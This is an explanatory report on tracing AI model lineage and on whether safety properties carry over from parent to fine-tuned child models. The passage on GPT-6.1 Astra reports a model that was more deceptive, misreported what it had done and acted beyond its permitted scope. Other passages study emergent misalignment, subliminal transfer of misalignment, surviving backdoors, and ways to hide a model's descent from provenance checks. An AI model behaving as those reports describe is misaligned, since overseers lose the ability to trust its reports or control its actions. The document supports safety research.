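Whether we treat a lineage as a class or an individual affects what a safety finding about it can mean. Suppose we define A1's family as the class of models that give sycophantic answers to about 30% of the test prompts. Every member then has the property by definition, but we have to run the test to find out which models are members. If we instead define the family by descent from A1, we can establish membership without running the test. A2 then belongs to the family even though its rate is 20% and A1's is 30%, while an unrelated model at exactly 30% doesn't. But membership then guarantees nothing about the rate, so anyone who wants to infer A2's behaviour from A1's needs a separate reason to think that the trait passes from parent to child.

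Dupré's *What Species Are Individuals?* helps locate a weak spot in the analogy with species. Dupré holds that a lineage is a process, and that a process counts as an individual only if it is significantly integrated. Sexual reproduction is the most plausible source of this integration because it keeps mixing the members' genes. But most species reproduce asexually, and in those we might say that each organism starts a new lineage.

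Models mostly multiply asexually. Once a customer has copied and fine-tuned A1, the copy need not change in step with A2. Merging restores some mixing, and a developer who applies the same updates to all its versions may keep them similar for a while. Otherwise, A1's descendants change independently of one another. Quarfood (1999), in *The individuality of species*, concludes that we can think of species as individuals but don't have to. That also seems reasonable for model families, though the case for treating a family as a single thing is stronger when somebody maintains it as one.

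### Testing descent from the weights

If descent is a matter of history, people who didn't observe the training have to infer it from evidence. They can consult the documentation, but a developer can omit a parent model or falsely claim to have trained a model from scratch. The weights also provide evidence, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly.

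Cisco released an open-source tool that looks for this trace. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* first compares the two models' architectures. If they don't match, it computes up to five statistics from the weights:

| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How similar selected tokens' embeddings are to one another within each model (an embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token) |
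| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of the embeddings' lengths, which reflects how often words occurred in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The few weights that rescale activations between layers, which stay stable during fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from the bottom of the network to the top |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights of corresponding layers, which should show almost no correlation if the models trained independently |

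The kit's identity score is a weighted average of these signals. If a signal cannot be computed, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, the kit leaves it out and gives the others more weight.

Some of the signals should also work on a model that someone has altered to hide its descent. As the small network in an earlier section showed, a person can reorder hidden units or rotate internal coordinates without changing any output. These changes could make a direct comparison of weight values unreliable, but they should not affect the first signal, because rotating all of a model's embeddings together preserves the angles between them.

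Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it classified all but four correctly (96.4%). It identified every pair in which one model was an ordinary fine-tuned or quantised version of the other. It also distinguished Llama-2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction with the same architecture. The errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer network into one with four layers and half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialist field. Cisco attributes these errors to the limits of comparing weights in pairs.

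The accuracy figure is probably too high. According to the kit's documentation, Cisco calibrated the signals' weights on a benchmark of 111 pairs, apparently the same one it used to measure accuracy. A fairer test would use pairs left out of the calibration.

The architecture check is a more serious problem. When two models match closely enough in architecture, the kit's verdict is "Confirmed Match", regardless of the weight signals. Under Cisco's constitution, architecture is never sufficient evidence. Two independent runs of one recipe have the same architecture by design, so the kit will probably report a confirmed match, although under the constitution they count as independent. A user who needs to tell such runs apart should use the identity score instead of the verdict.

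Chang and colleagues applied the kit to the Nemotron models, whose lineage can be checked against NVIDIA's documentation. For each model, they found the 15 nearest neighbours by identity score in a catalogue of 184 models and counted how many were Qwen models. They then repeated the test with a method from the company VAIL that fingerprints a model by its behaviour as it processes fixed inputs, this time using the 100 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 1,159 models.

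| | Share of Qwen among neighbours, by weights | Share of Qwen among neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron models built on Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Built on NVIDIA's weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Built on Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order. The effect is clear for groups but modest for a single model. About three of a Qwen-based Nemotron's 15 nearest neighbours by weights were Qwen models, compared with about two expected by chance. Some of the other neighbours may be Nemotrons that also came from Qwen, which would make this figure too low as a measure of shared descent.

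In the middle row, the NVIDIA-based models' weights are no closer to Qwen's than chance would predict, but their behaviour seems somewhat closer. We would expect this if the models had learned from Qwen's outputs without inheriting its weights, which is a different kind of descent. Chang and colleagues don't claim that this happened, and they point out that shared data, tokenizers or training objectives can also make models alike.

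### Comparing what a child kept with what it lost

Shang and colleagues look for a relationship between three models, where Cisco compares two. Their idea is that a parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning altered or erased. To test whether P is the parent of C, an examiner proceeds as follows:

1. Build an artificial "evolution model" from the difference between the two. If θ₀ is the set of weights from which P's own training began, the evolution model has the weights

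$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

2. Give all three models the same probe questions. For language models, the researchers took 50 prompts from each of six datasets and collected five answers to each prompt.
3. Encode each model's answers and compress them into one list of 512 numbers, its knowledge vector. Call the three vectors h_P, h_C and h_Δ.
4. Combine the child's vector with the evolution model's, using a small network Φ, and measure how closely the result points in the same direction as the parent's vector:

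$$S = \text{sim}\big(h_P,\ \Phi(h_C, h_\Delta)\big)$$

5. Declare descent if S exceeds a threshold.

For A1 and A2, θ₀ would be B. If a weight is 0.40 in B, 0.50 in A1 and 0.60 in A2, it is 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.30 in the evolution model. Φ is learned from pairs whose relationship is known, with true parent-child pairs as positive examples and other pairs as negative ones.

Shang and colleagues offer a proof that only a real descendant can satisfy the relationship. The proof assumes that the difference between unrelated models never has the structure that fine-tuning produces, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

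On models from the public repository Hugging Face, the method detected 97% of true relationships in a Llama-3.1-8B family and 99% in a Qwen2.5-1.5B family, with false alarms for 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. An earlier method, Neural Phylogeny, detected about 80% in each family, with false alarms for 33% and 21%. On 20 more models from the Phi-4, Qwen-3, Mistral and Gemma families, the method detected 98% or 99%, but with only about five models per family, a difference of one percentage point means little.

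The score also falls with each generation. Shang and colleagues trained more than 500 image classifiers, for which the score typically peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 between parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 between grandparent and grandchild, and 0.39 to 0.45 one generation further apart. Unrelated models mostly stayed below 0.20. The drop between generations helps to reject a false claim of parenthood by somebody who holds only the grandparent. The evidence for language models is less direct, because the researchers tested siblings instead of grandparents and grandchildren, reasoning that both pairs are two rounds of fine-tuning apart.

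Step 1 is impossible if A3 has a different architecture from A1, because one model's weights cannot be subtracted from the other's. Shang and colleagues instead distill the suspect model into a network with the parent's architecture and test that network. They tried this on image classifiers, simulating a thief who had distilled the stolen model into a small network. When the small network was 65% accurate, compared with 90% for the original, the test detected 76% of cases. At 49% accuracy, it detected 36%. They describe the 76% result as almost perfect detection, although the test missed about a quarter of cases.

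Heavy pruning also weakened the test for language models, and so did training a stolen model to answer the probe questions as an unrelated model would. Using new probe questions should counter that training. The examiner also needs the weights of both models, and getting them from a commercial service may require a court order.

### Reconstructing a family tree from log-likelihoods

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to reconstruct a whole tree, including the direction of each arrow, without using the weights. Similarity alone cannot establish direction because it is symmetric. Direction matters for safety because, if A2 descends from A1, a fault that first arose in A2's training does not threaten users of A1.

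The method relies on a simple fact about fine-tuning, which raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it should inherit most of its parent's gains and add one of its own. To measure the gains, an examiner feeds a model a question x and a fixed answer y, and reads off the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. The average of the logarithms is the log-likelihood:

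$$S = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model assigns to them, each given the question and the preceding tokens. S is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. For each training task τ, the examiner averages S over some examples for two models, f and m, and subtracts f's average from m's. The result, δ_τ(f→m), is m's gain over f on that task.

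If f is the parent of m, there should be one large gain and hardly any other change. If f is a more distant ancestor, there should be two or more gains. If f is a descendant of m, there should be losses, and if the two are on different branches, both gains and losses. A single score captures all four cases:

$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)},\ |\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

Here δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest gains, and δ_min is the lowest value, which is negative if there is a loss. The score is high only when one gain is much larger than all the others.

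Suppose that A1 came from training B on dialogue, A2 from training A1 on mathematics, and C from training A1 on law. The examiner measures these invented log-likelihoods:

| Model | Dialogue | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −2.0 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| A1 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| A2 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| C | −1.2 | −1.9 | −1.3 |

Which model is A2's parent?

- **B:** the gains are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.0, so the score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. B looks like a grandparent.
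- **A1:** the gains are −0.1, 0.8 and 0.0, so the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.
- **C:** the gains are −0.1, 0.9 and −0.9, so the score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

A1 clearly scores highest. A2 as the parent of A1 scores 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, so the direction is also clear. The examiner computes this score for every ordered pair and uses a standard algorithm to find the tree with the highest total. In this example, that tree is the true one, with a total of 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.3.

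Ogawa and colleagues leave merging out, and the example shows why. Suppose A4 is a merged model with log-likelihoods of −1.2, −1.4 and −1.7, roughly midway between its parents'. As candidate parents, A1, A2 and C each score 0.1 and B scores 0.3, so the method would make A4 a child of B, which is not one of its actual parents.

To test the method, the researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models from three base models with 3 or 8 billion weights, using tasks such as arithmetic problems, summaries and translation. These are the shares of models for which each approach found the right parent:

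| Approach | Examiner has the training examples | Examiner has similar examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Guess that every model is a child of the root | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| The score above | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| A simpler variant that compares lists of learned tasks | 83.7% | 50.0% |

With the training examples, the score picks the wrong parent about a quarter of the time, and the simpler variant does better. Without them, the score does slightly better than the variant but is wrong nearly half the time. On the trees built from the 8-billion-weight model, it was right for only 23.3% of models, worse than the naive guess. Ogawa and colleagues attribute the drop to the method detecting a model's fit to its particular training examples more than its skill at the task. The method recognised an ancestor's task in 22 of 24 cases with the training examples, but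 in fewer than half with similar examples.

The conditions were also favourable. The examiner knew the root of the tree and the full list of tasks, and had access to every model in the family. An outsider examining a commercial service would often have none of these, and many services don't return the probabilities the method needs.

When weights are available, there is little reason to use it. Ogawa and colleagues report that joining the models whose weights lie closest together recovered every parent–child link in their trees, but not which model was the parent. An older method, MoTHer, infers the direction from the weights too, using kurtosis, a measure of how many weights lie unusually far from the average.

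### Ancestry and safety

All these methods test for ancestry, and the ones based on weights work partly because they are insensitive to the changes that matter most for safety. Cisco's kit looks for signals that stay stable during fine-tuning, which is how developers usually make a model less sycophantic or more willing to refuse. If one child of A1 were trained to stop flattering users and another to flatter them more, the kit should report both as close relatives of A1, perhaps with nearly equal scores.

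If a link between A2 and A1 is confirmed, the 30% finding suggests which test a customer of A2 might run first, but it is not an estimate of A2's rate. Failing to find a link doesn't rule out the same problem, since two sizes of one product family can be unrelated by Cisco's definition and still have been trained on the same contaminated documents. In a post on the Nemotron research, Cisco describes fingerprints as evidence for further inquiry, not automatic proof of risk.

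Lineage is most useful after somebody has found a fault. If investigators discover a backdoor in A1, they should examine its descendants next. Without knowing the lineage, they might never consider A4, because it carries another company's name.

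## Which safety properties pass from one model to its successors

If model A2 descends from A1, its training began with A1's weights, but we can't tell from this alone how much of A1's behaviour survived. Further training can preserve a safety property, erode it, or introduce one that the parent model lacked. Researchers have found all three outcomes, sometimes in the same model.

An evaluator who wants to reuse A1's result needs to know how far children usually stray from their parents. Suppose one parent has many children, and we subtract the parent's score on some test from each child's. Call the average of these shifts μ and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread, σ. If we use the parent's score as the prediction for every child, then

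$$\text{mean squared error} = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

If the children all shift by about the same amount (small σ), we can estimate μ by testing a few of them and correct our predictions for the rest. If σ is larger than μ, the correction removes less than half of the error.

### Abilities and refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Backdoors planted in a model can survive later safety training, as Gong and colleagues note. Refusals seem more fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies that found that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic text would not prevent this, because the examples contain none.

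Refusals can erode while abilities stay much the same. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers used ordinary question-answering data to fine-tune models that accept spoken input. For one of them, Kimi-Audio, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 53.46 percentage points, while accuracy on a set of reasoning problems fell by only 5.30. Reasoning accuracy fell by 4.00 points in a second model and rose by 0.70 in a third. The researchers tested reasoning to check whether the models complied with harmful requests simply because they had deteriorated overall and could no longer follow instructions properly. The small changes in accuracy make that explanation unlikely.

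The study did not test whether dangerous abilities persist as well as general reasoning did. If they do, a finding about A1's capabilities would be more likely to remain true of A2 than a finding about A1's refusals. This would make A2 less safe, because it would still have the dangerous abilities but would refuse harmful requests less often.

Whether a child looks safer than its parent can also depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The child gave harmful answers much less often than its parent on the SORRY-Bench benchmark, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent.

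A model's safety can also depend on its settings. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that safety changed from one training stage of OLMo 3 to the next. It also found that switching Qwen3's "thinking" mode on or off changed the model's safety, although the weights stayed the same. A fair comparison of parent and child therefore has to use the same mode, test and judge for both.

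### Siblings with one parent

Studies of a few hand-picked models can show that erosion happens, but not how often. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measured erosion in nine models from one small Llama family and five from a small Qwen family. The researchers chose well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals.

A much larger sample comes from Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), who downloaded 213 adapters from Hugging Face for *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the parent model's own weights stay frozen. Of these, 121 were for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Google's Gemma3-12B-it, so each group consists of siblings with one parent.

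The researchers gave every model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, ranging in size from violence (327 requests) to political persuasion (20). An AI judge scored each answer from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. For sibling i and category c, the shift is

$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(\text{sibling } i) - e_c(\text{parent})$$

where e_c is the average score in the category. A positive shift means that the sibling complies more than its parent did.

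In many categories the siblings had become riskier on average, but both families had become safer on copyright. For Qwen, the shifts were relatively large in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. In many categories the standard deviation was larger than the average shift, so knowing the average would not help much in predicting a particular sibling's shift. As an invented example, suppose the average shift is +0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 31% of the siblings became safer despite the average increase in risk, and correcting for the average removes only a fifth of the mean squared error. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to test each fine-tuned model, category by category.

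The parent's result still has some predictive value. Yoshida and colleagues called a model "largely unchanged" in a category if its score had moved by less than 0.08 points from the parent's. As a baseline for another experiment, they always guessed the most common label, which was right 64.6% of the time on held-out Qwen siblings and 53.7% of the time on held-out Gemma siblings. That label was almost certainly "largely unchanged", because the guess did equally well whether or not the labels distinguished slight shifts from substantial ones. The parent's score was therefore a good prediction in more than half of these cases, but it is hard to tell in advance which siblings and categories will be the exceptions.

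That other experiment tested whether the fine-tuned models could identify the exceptions themselves. When the researchers asked the held-back Qwen models how their safety had changed, the models gave the right direction 12.9% of the time, counting answers that fitted no label as wrong. The researchers then trained a second adapter to make models describe their own changes, which raised the figure to 72.6%. When both the siblings and the categories were new, accuracy was 56.3% for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always guessing the most common label. The adapter is more useful than these gaps suggest, because always guessing that label never flags a model that has changed, but it's not accurate enough to replace testing.

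The spread among ordinary commercial fine-tunes could be larger or smaller than in this sample. Seventeen of the Qwen adapters are checkpoints from one group's programming runs and probably resemble one another, which would narrow the sample's spread. Others, judging by their names, come from safety research meant to change how models refuse, which would widen it.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

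In the studies described so far, training weakened or strengthened a property the parent already had. Training can also produce misbehaviour the parent never showed. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks…*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every training answer contained a security flaw, and none mentioned it. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

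Betley and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to its fine-tuning data, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model judge the answers. Unexpectedly, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. It recommended illegal acts, praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

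Comparison models trained on secure code did not show this effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the cause is the intent the training examples seem to show, with the model learning from an assistant that quietly harms its users. This would fit work on persona vectors, which suggests that one pattern of activity can drive many kinds of bad behaviour.

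A third comparison used models that researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models, which did become broadly misaligned, typically still refused explicit harmful requests. If a customer had fine-tuned A1 on insecure code, a standard refusal test might have correctly shown no change in refusals since A1 but missed the broader misalignment.

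The format of a test also affects its results. Models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code, which resembled their training data. This happened even with models that had shown no emergent misalignment on the plain questions. In another experiment, the misbehaviour appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger. Repeating the parent's test on the child may therefore not be enough, and it helps to know what the child was trained on.

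To see when the change happens, the researchers trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure or insecure code and tested a checkpoint every ten steps. The two groups began to diverge on measures of misalignment after about 40 steps. Their coding behaviour diverged earlier and kept improving afterwards, so stopping training early would not be a simple remedy. Two checkpoints from one run can therefore differ in misalignment even if only a few dozen steps separate them.

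Emergent misalignment does not depend on earlier training as an assistant, because Betley and colleagues also produced it in the base version of the same Qwen model. A customer who started from B instead of A1 would run the same kind of risk. The base model's misalignment rate was higher than the assistant's, but the researchers advise caution about the figures because some answers could count either as insecure code or as misalignment.

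A later descendant can also lose the problem. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Betley and colleagues, found that further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when they came from a different narrow field. A fault in a parent model is therefore a reason to test its descendants, but it doesn't show that they still have the fault.

### Subliminal learning

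A model can also acquire a trait from another model's outputs when the trait is nowhere to be seen in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. Their main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
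2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these sequences, without the system prompt.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The results were similar for four other animals and five trees. Number sequences from a teacher with no favourite animal had no comparable effect.

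Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in this way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make a misaligned teacher, then removed sequences containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

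Two results suggest that the numbers don't contain a reference to owls that the filter missed. When the researchers put the same sequences into a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences didn't change. Models trained on numbers from a different model also generally failed to pick up the trait. The researchers tried every pairing of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and the only different models that reliably influenced each other were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. According to an interview with an OpenAI developer, those two started from the same initial weights, while mini and nano did not.

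### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. It covers a simplified case in which teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀ and each takes one small training step.

The teacher moves first. Let L be a measure of error that falls as the model favours owls more. Training changes the teacher's weights in the direction Δ_T that reduces L fastest, by a small amount ε:

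$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student then trains to match the teacher's output on some input x, which need have nothing to do with owls. Let g be the list of numbers that says how much the output on x changes when each weight changes. Because the two models started out identical, the gap between their outputs is due entirely to the teacher's step, and is about ε(g · Δ_T). If the student reduces the square of this gap, its own step is

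$$\Delta_S \approx 2\varepsilon\,(g\cdot\Delta_T)\,g$$

To see whether the student moves the same way as the teacher, take the dot product of the two steps:

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx 2\varepsilon\,(g\cdot\Delta_T)^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the product is exactly zero, a small enough step also reduces L, so the student favours owls slightly more. The full proof covers networks with many outputs and the error measure language models normally use.

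Suppose a network has two weights, Δ_T is (1, 2), ε is 0.1 and g is (3, −1). Then g · Δ_T is 1 and the student's step is (0.6, −0.2). The second weight moves the opposite way from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's step and Δ_T is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so overall the student still moves towards the teacher.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The experiments also went well beyond the theorem's assumptions, training for many steps and on filtered text instead of the teacher's full outputs. Cloud and colleagues say the precise conditions for subliminal learning in practice remain an open question.

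The effect can be strong, as an experiment with a small network for recognising handwritten digits shows. Researchers gave the network extra outputs that had no meaning and trained one copy, the teacher, on digits as usual. A second copy, the student, started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student became good at recognising digits, although its training included no digit images or labels.

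### What A3 could inherit from A2

The argument does not apply to A3, because it started from its own random weights. When two models start from different weights, most of the gap between their outputs is unrelated to the teacher's new trait. Cloud and colleagues show that the student's step is then roughly the same as if the teacher had never acquired the trait. We should therefore expect little to pass from A2 to A3 in this hidden way.

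A2's sycophancy can still pass to A3 through the content of the training answers. If those answers flatter the user, A3 will learn to flatter, as any other student model would. But if a trigger never fired while A2 was writing the answers, A3 has seen no examples of the triggered behaviour and probably does not have it, although the researchers did not test triggers.

However, in the digit experiments, some subliminal learning returned when a student with different starting weights first learned to imitate the teacher as it was before training. In one set of tests, the student reached about 37% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Distillation is this kind of imitation. Suppose A3 has learned to behave much like A2, and the developer then trains A2 further and accidentally gives it a new fault. If the developer later updates A3 with filtered text from the new A2, A3 might acquire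 part of the fault.

The risk is greater among models that share weights. A2 and the customer's version both began as A1, so if the customer trained its version on text from A2, filtering that text would offer less protection. The same applies when a developer uses A1's outputs to train A1 into A2. Cloud and colleagues point out that companies routinely train models on the outputs of earlier versions.

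### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA is a common kind of adapter. To each large table of frozen weights, W₀, it adds the product of two much thinner tables, U and V:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,UV$$

α sets the strength of the change, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

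The researchers repeated the animal experiment with open models at different ranks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect grew with the rank and then shrank. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

The transferred preference also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 8.9% of the time. After rank-32 LoRA training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, it named them 50.4% of the time with the default system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. Much of the learned change took effect at a single word of the default prompt, "Qwen". Switching the adapter on only at that word recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

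These results don't contradict the theorem, because a slight pull in the first step may have no measurable effect after thousands more steps. They also don't settle what happened in the GPT-4.1 experiments, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But they make it less likely that ordinary distillation, which trains all the weights, passes on hidden traits to an important degree. Where the effect occurs, an evaluator who tests without the training prompt could easily miss it.

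Looking only for the teacher's known trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the intended trait can transfer in a cluster with related ones.

### Successive commercial releases

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 before a planned October release, is a commercial example of a successor that did worse on safety. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could also continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

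At the same time, the model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. The same training may have caused both changes, but OpenAI was still investigating. If OpenAI had relied on its results for GPT-6 Astra, it would have released a model less honest about its own work than those results implied.

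The public evidence doesn't show how much worse the model was. Jain said it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not name the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model as the shelved one. In the invented family, this would be like discarding A1 and training a new assistant from B. The new model could avoid faults that came from the shelved model's later training, but it might inherit any that came from pre-training.

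The name GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the model was trained from GPT-6 Astra, but press reports do not identify its starting weights. Among OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano reportedly have different initialisations, while GPT-4.1 reportedly shares one with GPT-4o. Someone using names to trace inherited faults would therefore have compared GPT-4.1 with the mini and nano models instead of with GPT-4o.

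GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share an initialisation but were not equally robust to fine-tuning on insecure code. Neither gave any misaligned answers to the open-ended questions before fine-tuning, but afterwards GPT-4.1 gave them more than twice as often as GPT-4o. A customer choosing which model to fine-tune could not have predicted this difference from their equal scores beforehand.

Even when several descendants share a fault, Gong and colleagues warn, this does not by itself show that they inherited it.

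In the table, "parent" means the model whose weights the child started from. In subliminal learning this is the untrained student, not the teacher.

| Property | Type of change | Did the parent's result predict the child's? |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning in audio models | Fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers | Roughly; accuracy changed by between −5.30 and +0.70 points |
| Kimi-Audio's resistance to harmful requests | The same | No; their success rate rose by 53.46 points |
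| Harmful compliance in 13 categories | 213 public adapters for two parents (Yoshida and colleagues) | In about half to two-thirds of held-back cases; the others shifted in both directions |
| Planted backdoor | Later safety training | It can, because the backdoor may survive |
| Refusal of explicit harmful requests | Fine-tuning on insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | Typically yes |
| Misaligned answers to open-ended questions | The same | No; the rate rose from 0% to 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1 |
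| Preference for owls | Training on an owl-loving teacher's numbers, same initialisation (Cloud and colleagues) | No; it rose from 12% to over 60%, and the teacher was the better guide |
| Animal preferences | The same kind of training, different initialisation | Mostly; the teacher's preference did not reliably pass on |
| Honesty about actions and staying within scope | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, descent unconfirmed | No; the newer model did worse |

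## Comparing the internals of models from different training runs

A1's test results often don't predict A2's behaviour well, but repeating every test on every new version takes a lot of work. Comparing the models' internals might take less. For example, if researchers have built a detector that identifies sycophancy or harmful requests from A1's activations, they could reuse it on A2, but only if it still measures the same thing there.

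The simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations h at one layer:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The trained probe flags any input whose score reaches a threshold.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a linear probe on it has weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0. A harmful request that produces the activations (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9. A second model might have the same representations, rotated by 90 degrees. The same request then produces (−0.1, 0.9) and scores −0.1. The second model has lost no information, and a probe rotated by the same angle, to (0, 1), would again give 0.9. A low score on a new model can therefore mean that the information is gone or only that it lies along a different direction. High scores are ambiguous too,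 because the new model may represent something unrelated along (1, 0).

### Models that started from different random weights

Parts of a network have no privileged internal coordinates, so separate training runs can settle on different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) looked for this in nine runs, with different random seeds, of Pythia-70m, an open model with 70 million weights.

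McCann used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

$$f_j = \max(0,\ e_j \cdot h + c_j), \qquad \tilde h = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b$$

The encoder vector e_j and the constant c_j determine how strongly feature j fires, and the decoder vector d_j is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Ideally each feature stands for something people can recognise, such as a refusal.

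McCann trained a dictionary on one run's activations and found that it reconstructed another run's activations worse than a constant guess at their average. McCann then computed the single rotation that best aligned the two runs' activations on one batch of text. With this rotation, the dictionary's reconstruction score on the second run came within 0.025 of its score on the first, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

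Comparing only the dictionaries would have missed the problem, because 98% of the features had a counterpart with a similar decoder vector in the other run's dictionary. This is puzzling, since McCann describes the rotation as essentially random, and a random rotation should scramble the decoder vectors too. The result needs replication for that reason and because the models are so small.

If this result holds for larger models, a probe trained on A2 would be useless on A3, which started from its own random weights, without a way to map one model's activations onto the other's. A probe trained on A1 is more likely to work on A2, because A2's training started from A1's weights, but this depends on how far that training shifted the model's internal representations.

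### Probes carried from parent to child

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base on text from its stronger model, R1. These "distilled" models start from the base's weights, so they are more like A2 than A3.

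Tsatsos measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and their AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the children. The change was −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other benchmarks.

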